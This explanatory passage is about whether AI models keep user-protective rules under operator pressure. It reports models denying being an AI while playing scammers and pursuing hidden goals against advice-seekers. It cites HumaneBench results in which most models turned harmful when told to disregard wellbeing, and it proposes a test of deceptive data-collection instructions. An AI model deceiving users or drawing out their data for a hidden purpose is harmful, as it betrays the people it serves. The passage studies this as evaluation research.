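A rule about how a model should behave protects users only if the model follows it even when an operator tells it not to. Some models have refused to collect personal data or to play a scammer, but others have denied being an AI when given a scammer's persona, or pursued hidden goals against people who asked them for advice.

HumaneBench, a test that Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, compared how models behaved by default with how they behaved when instructed to disregard users' wellbeing. Most became harmful under those instructions, while a few continued to act in users' interests. The scenarios covered topics such as unhealthy attachment and respect for users' attention, so the results don't show whether the models would have collected personal data.

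No published test seems to measure how often the leading models of late 2026 obey an instruction to draw out users' data for a hidden purpose. The closest trials used older models and studied people, so they needed chatbots that would comply. A useful test would give each model the same list of questions to ask users, with different explanations, some honest and some plainly deceptive, and record when it asked them, refused or told the user what was going on.

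Even a model that passed such a test would have trouble guarding against a careful operator, because it can refuse an instruction to lie but cannot check what happens to users' answers.
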